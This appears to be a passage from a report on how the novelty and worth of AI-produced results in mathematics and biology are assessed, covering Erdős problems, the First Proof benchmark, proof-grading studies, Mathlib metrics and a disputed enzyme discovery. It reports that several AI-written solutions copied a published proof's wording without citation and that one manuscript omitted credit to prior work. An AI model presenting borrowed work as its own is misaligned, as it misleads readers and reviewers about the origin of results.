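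The human comparison is a more independent check. People read pairs of completed sentences, one from a specially trained model and one from a baseline, and chose the more creative. The version trained on novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines, including GPT-4o, and the version that also used the quality score did slightly worse. But the 320 judgements covered 20 pairings, or 16 each, so a model that won 12 of its 16 comparisons could have a true win rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

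Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt hadn't asked for any, but they don't give a rate. The cause may be the training data, since some of the pairs came from tests of malevolent creativity, in which people invent ways to do harm. The weights would have made this worse wherever a harmful answer was also ingenious, because novelty, diversity and surprise don't measure harm, and in a sum a low score for quality can't cancel high scores on the other three.

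## How have AI results in mathematics and biology been graded for novelty and worth?

In October 2025, AI systems were finding forgotten solutions to mathematical problems. By late 2026, they had settled famous problems. Computers could check many of the proofs, but mathematicians still had to judge how new and important the results were.

### Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind more than a thousand problems, ranging from minor curiosities to central questions in the study of numbers and networks. In 2023 the British mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved. "Open" meant only that nobody connected with the site knew of a solution.

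In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found papers Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

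By about February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature searches of this kind. By comparison, the site had reclassified 111 problems in the 20 months to August 2025. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 without its author realising. These searches produced no new mathematics, but they were very useful because a forgotten proof is as useful as a new one to someone who needs the answer.

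People who used AI to look for new proofs often learned that the problems had already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that on Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI model's proof of Erdős problem 333, believing it was the first. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody found an earlier solution. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this a milestone but noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

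The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported the results of giving Gemini 700 conjectures from Bloom's list. The team solved four problems and found existing solutions to nine more. Counting all 13 as discoveries would have overstated the number of new results more than threefold.

### Tao's trade-off between autonomy and novelty

Tao started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In January 2026 Tao described the recent solutions as a spectrum with four parts:

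1. **AI alone.** The solutions are short and mostly follow a standard technique. In many cases someone then found a very similar published result with a similar proof.
2. **AI improving an existing solution.** The system turns a partial solution into a full one, for example, or tightens the numbers in a proof.
3. **People and AI working closely together.** The AI tools supply crucial calculations or prove key steps, and the result is moderately complicated and new.
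4. **People doing the mathematics.** They write a difficult research paper mostly by traditional means and use AI for code, references or pictures.

Tao saw a trade-off between how much of the work AI did and how difficult or novel the solution tended to be. The list fitted the evidence of the time, but it couldn't be used to test this idea, because each category describes both how much AI did and how hard the problem was, and none covers an autonomous solution to a difficult problem.

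One such solution came in spring 2026, when Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, which Erdős had posed in 1966. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The proof surprised specialists because they had always begun by restating the problem in terms of probability, whereas the model worked with it as Erdős had stated it (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

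On 20 May an internal OpenAI model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field, to disprove Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, the advice would have been to accept it "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians also reused the idea, which is better evidence of its importance than praise on the day of the announcement. Within weeks they had improved the result, and four of them had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

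On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It also reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The solved problems included the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. January's trade-off no longer holds at the top of the field, although it may still describe what public models do with minor problems.

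Leech and colleagues also count 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics among those solved. AI systems made that ranking, so the figure reflects the AI systems' judgment of importance.

### Unpublished problems

The Erdős record shows how hard it is to tell whether an AI solved a problem or found an answer already in print. To avoid this problem, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used ten questions that had come up in the research of eleven mathematicians, who had answered them but not published the answers. They encrypted the answers, posted the questions in February 2026 and released the answers about a week later. Each proof was about five pages or less.

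The group tested about 20 candidate questions on AI models and accepted only those for which the models found no earlier answer. It gave the systems unrestricted internet access during the test because the answers were not supposed to be online. But a partial proof for one question soon surfaced. Martin Hairer, the mathematician who posed it, had overlooked an old copy on a personal website that an internet archive had preserved.

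In the stricter June round, the organisers ran all the systems themselves, giving them no human help, and had 30 specialists referee the anonymous solutions (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They had already dropped two candidate problems because AI tests showed that the answers followed quickly from published results. Four systems produced 39 solutions, and seven of the ten problems received at least one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision.

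The referees also assessed whether each solution contained new ideas, and their reports differed sharply between problems. On a problem about random processes, one system impressed the referees with a correct proof unlike the human one. On a problem in geometry, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar case. Several solutions borrowed that paper's phrasing line by line, along with its labels, without citing it. The referees would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. The four overall ratings, from "essentially flawless" to "rejected", depend on errors and how easily someone could repair them, so a borrowed argument and an original one could earn the same rating.

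For the October round, the organisers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but that reviewers judged only seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of Astra's to have cited earlier work adequately. Attribution isn't the same as novelty, but poor attribution tends to make readers give an argument's author too much credit. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the June and October results into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

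First Proof can show that a system solved a problem without copying the solution. The result is new only in something like Boden's psychological sense, since the person who set the problem already had a proof. The design also gives little evidence of importance. Many of the February questions were steps in larger proofs and too small to publish on their own, and the organisers had no proposal for testing whether AI can pose interesting questions or invent useful definitions.

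Epoch AI (2026) instead built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, 17 of which people or AI systems have since solved. None of the models tested had training data later than June, so they couldn't have memorised those solutions. A claim of novelty could still be wrong if a forgotten paper had already settled the problem, as one had for problem 333.

### Four grades for the October proofs

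A solved problem can be famous even if the methods in the proof are familiar. Ying Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, therefore graded the methods in OpenAI's October release separately from the theorems. The release began with 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 "families" of related papers, and Xie chose 38 families whose problems were prominent. For each one an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, read the source, picked out up to three devices such as a lemma or a construction, traced how the proof used them, and looked for precedents. Each device or family then received one of four grades:

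- **New:** no precedent turned up, even if the parts are classical.
- **New combination:** the ingredients are established, but their combination or application appears new.
- **Incremental:** the device refines or varies an established technique.
- **Unclear:** the available evidence didn't support a classification.

Xie gives no totals, because many verdicts mix two grades. Sorting the verdicts in the paper's two summary tables gives these counts:

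| Verdict on the family | Families | Example of a theorem in this group |
|---|---|---|
| New | 16 | Five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ |
| Mixed or borderline | 12 | Fractions approximate π about as closely as they do a typical number |
| New combination | 9 | All free group factors, a family of infinite-dimensional algebras, are isomorphic |
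| Incremental | 1 | Fluid flows under suitable forces can carry out any computation |
| Unclear | 0 | |

The free group factors show why it is useful to grade a theorem and its method separately. Whether these factors are all isomorphic was a famous question that had been open for decades, so the theorem is new and important, but Xie graded the main method a "new combination". The grades also have little to do with formal checking. Eight of the 19 families that Xie's initial reading marked as having a Lean proof of the main result were graded new, as were eight of the other 19.

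The share graded new, 16 of 38, doesn't apply to the whole release, because Xie picked prominent problems and didn't systematically examine the families that only improve earlier bounds. The grades also depend on an AI reader's search. For some families in the second group of 21, the model relied on a few papers and its existing knowledge without a new search. Xie later used GPT-6 for a review that corrected mathematical statements but didn't validate the novelty verdicts. Xie acknowledges that an old Russian paper or an unpublished talk could have escaped notice. The lack of any "unclear" grades is also suspicious, given how technical the papers are and how uneven the searches were.

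The readings did uncover some missing credit. A manuscript on charged particles moving near the speed of light uses a method related to one by Cheverry and Ibrahim but never cites their work, although OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning cites it six times. At least four results also closely resembled human or AI-assisted work that appeared before the release.

Xie also tested worth by reusing a lemma from one of the proofs, which gave a lower bound on the size of certain three-layer logic circuits. Xie combined it with known techniques to obtain bounds for circuits with any fixed number of layers. This is one hand-picked case, but it is better evidence of the lemma's usefulness than a grade could be. Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 families.

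### Searching a formal library

A more mechanical approach is to look up a theorem in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and call it new if it isn't there. Ayrton Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, argues that a theorem's absence from Mathlib doesn't show that it is a new contribution. A trivial theorem may be missing because nobody thought it worth recording, and a substantial one may be missing because it appears only in ordinary papers.

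A match can mislead as well. Search indexes may contain the paper under examination, or later papers that repeat it, and either could make an original theorem look old. Porto's program, AViD Journal, therefore excludes the paper itself and anything published after it. It then runs up to three checks:

1. **Earlier existence.** The program searches Mathlib and, if it finds nothing, two indexes of about 9.2 million and 8.1 million statements from papers and books. A language model compares the closest matches with the theorem.
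2. **Triviality.** Lean tries six automatic proof methods, mostly for ten seconds each. If one succeeds, the program classes the theorem as trivial.
3. **Distance between proofs.** The program compares the set of earlier results that each proof uses.

For the last check, if *A* and *B* are the two sets of earlier results, the distance is

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If one proof uses four results, another uses five, and they share three, they use six in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The program first removes routine facts, because nearly every proof uses them. Mathlib's proofs contain 69,580 citations of the fact that a thing equals itself.

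The triviality check depends on what programmers have built into Lean. One automatic method has a shortcut that proves the square root of 2 irrational, so a naive check would classify this famous Greek theorem as trivial. Porto disables that method for statements about irrational numbers. The translation into Lean also matters, since one version of a theorem may take seconds to prove while another exceeds the time limit.

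Porto tested the program on papers whose authors had withdrawn them from a preprint server because they duplicated earlier work. The tests used only the papers' statements, not their proofs, so the distance check never ran. One problem was that a Lean file can compile and still state a different theorem from the paper's. Another was that the earlier results tended to predate online preprints and were missing from the indexes, so a better similarity formula wouldn't have helped. The server also deletes a paper's source files when its author withdraws it, which makes such a test hard to repeat.

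### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Even a perfect novelty check would not show whether a theorem deserves attention. Silvère Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied this question through the theorems mathematicians choose to highlight. Mathlib records these choices in three ways: contributors mark the main results of each file, curators link theorems from lists such as "100 theorems", and the documentation refers to some theorems by a name.

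Gangloff measured features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof relative to its statement, how long a chain of earlier results it rests on, and how many areas of mathematics it draws on. A score for theorem *x* in the eyes of evaluator *c* is a weighted sum of these features:

score_c(*x*) = Σₖ (*w*ₖ + *δ*_c,ₖ) × *φ*ₖ(*x*)

Here *φ*ₖ(*x*) is the value of feature *k*, *w*ₖ is the weight that all evaluators share, and *δ*_c,ₖ is evaluator *c*'s personal departure from it. To see how much the personal part matters, Gangloff dropped it and measured how well the shared weights alone predicted each evaluator's choices. The measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the probability that a highlighted theorem scores above one that isn't highlighted, so 0.5 is chance. The share of the signal that survives is

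share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

| Evaluator | AUROC, shared weights | AUROC, own weights | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors marking main results | 0.758 | 0.783 | 91% |
| Curators of lists | 0.829 | 0.833 | 99% |
| The community, through names | 0.822 | 0.830 | 98% |

Under the shared weights, a theorem scores higher if it has a long proof for a short statement, builds on a deep chain of earlier results, links several areas or differs from earlier theorems. It scores lower if a general language model assigns its statement a low probability, which is a reason not to treat improbable wording as a sign of worth.

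The shares look high partly because all three evaluators belong to one community and their choices helped set the shared weights. A stricter test applied Mathlib's weights to Metamath, a separate formal library. Mathlib's weights predicted Metamath's "100 theorems" list almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778), but they did worse than chance (0.416) on Metamath theorems with names that don't refer to a person, most of which are elementary laws.

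Personal taste had a small but real effect on which results authors highlighted. Gangloff treated each paper's author as an evaluator who highlights results by stating them in the introduction. Preferences estimated from two halves of one author's papers agreed four to six times as closely as those estimated from random sets of papers in the same field. Fields seemed to have no tastes of their own, since weights fitted to one field predicted its choices no better than pooled weights did. In Mathlib, that may partly be because there is less data for each field.

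A theorem's novelty does not determine how interesting it is. The law that a + b equals b + a is ancient and easy to prove, yet it has a name because people use it all the time. Fermat's little theorem, a seventeenth-century result about prime numbers, is also known by name. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 highlighted theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. A theorem about all whole numbers has a special case for multiples of 6, which may appear in no book. It would pass a search for duplicates, but few mathematicians would want to read it.

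The features were poor at spotting such variants. Once Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text, which had been written with the real theorem in mind, the real theorem scored highest in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice. The features also did badly on definitions. Later use was a better predictor of which definitions mathematicians highlighted than anything visible at the time. It may therefore be impossible to score the worth of a new definition until people have tried working with it.

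### An enzyme system and unpublished work

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker, and its databases can contain systems that nobody has described. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

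Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the novelty of Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports his view that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

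A search of published papers could not have settled this, because the Copenhagen work had not been published. First Proof relies on unpublished answers to rule out copying, but here unpublished work makes it hard for an outsider to tell who found something first. If the two findings are the same, the system was new to the literature but already known to the Copenhagen team. Both groups could have found it independently, but distinguishing that from the other explanations would require dated laboratory records and a full log of what people told the agents to look for.

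The find's worth is just as uncertain, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Similarly, researchers first described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments did not show that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007.
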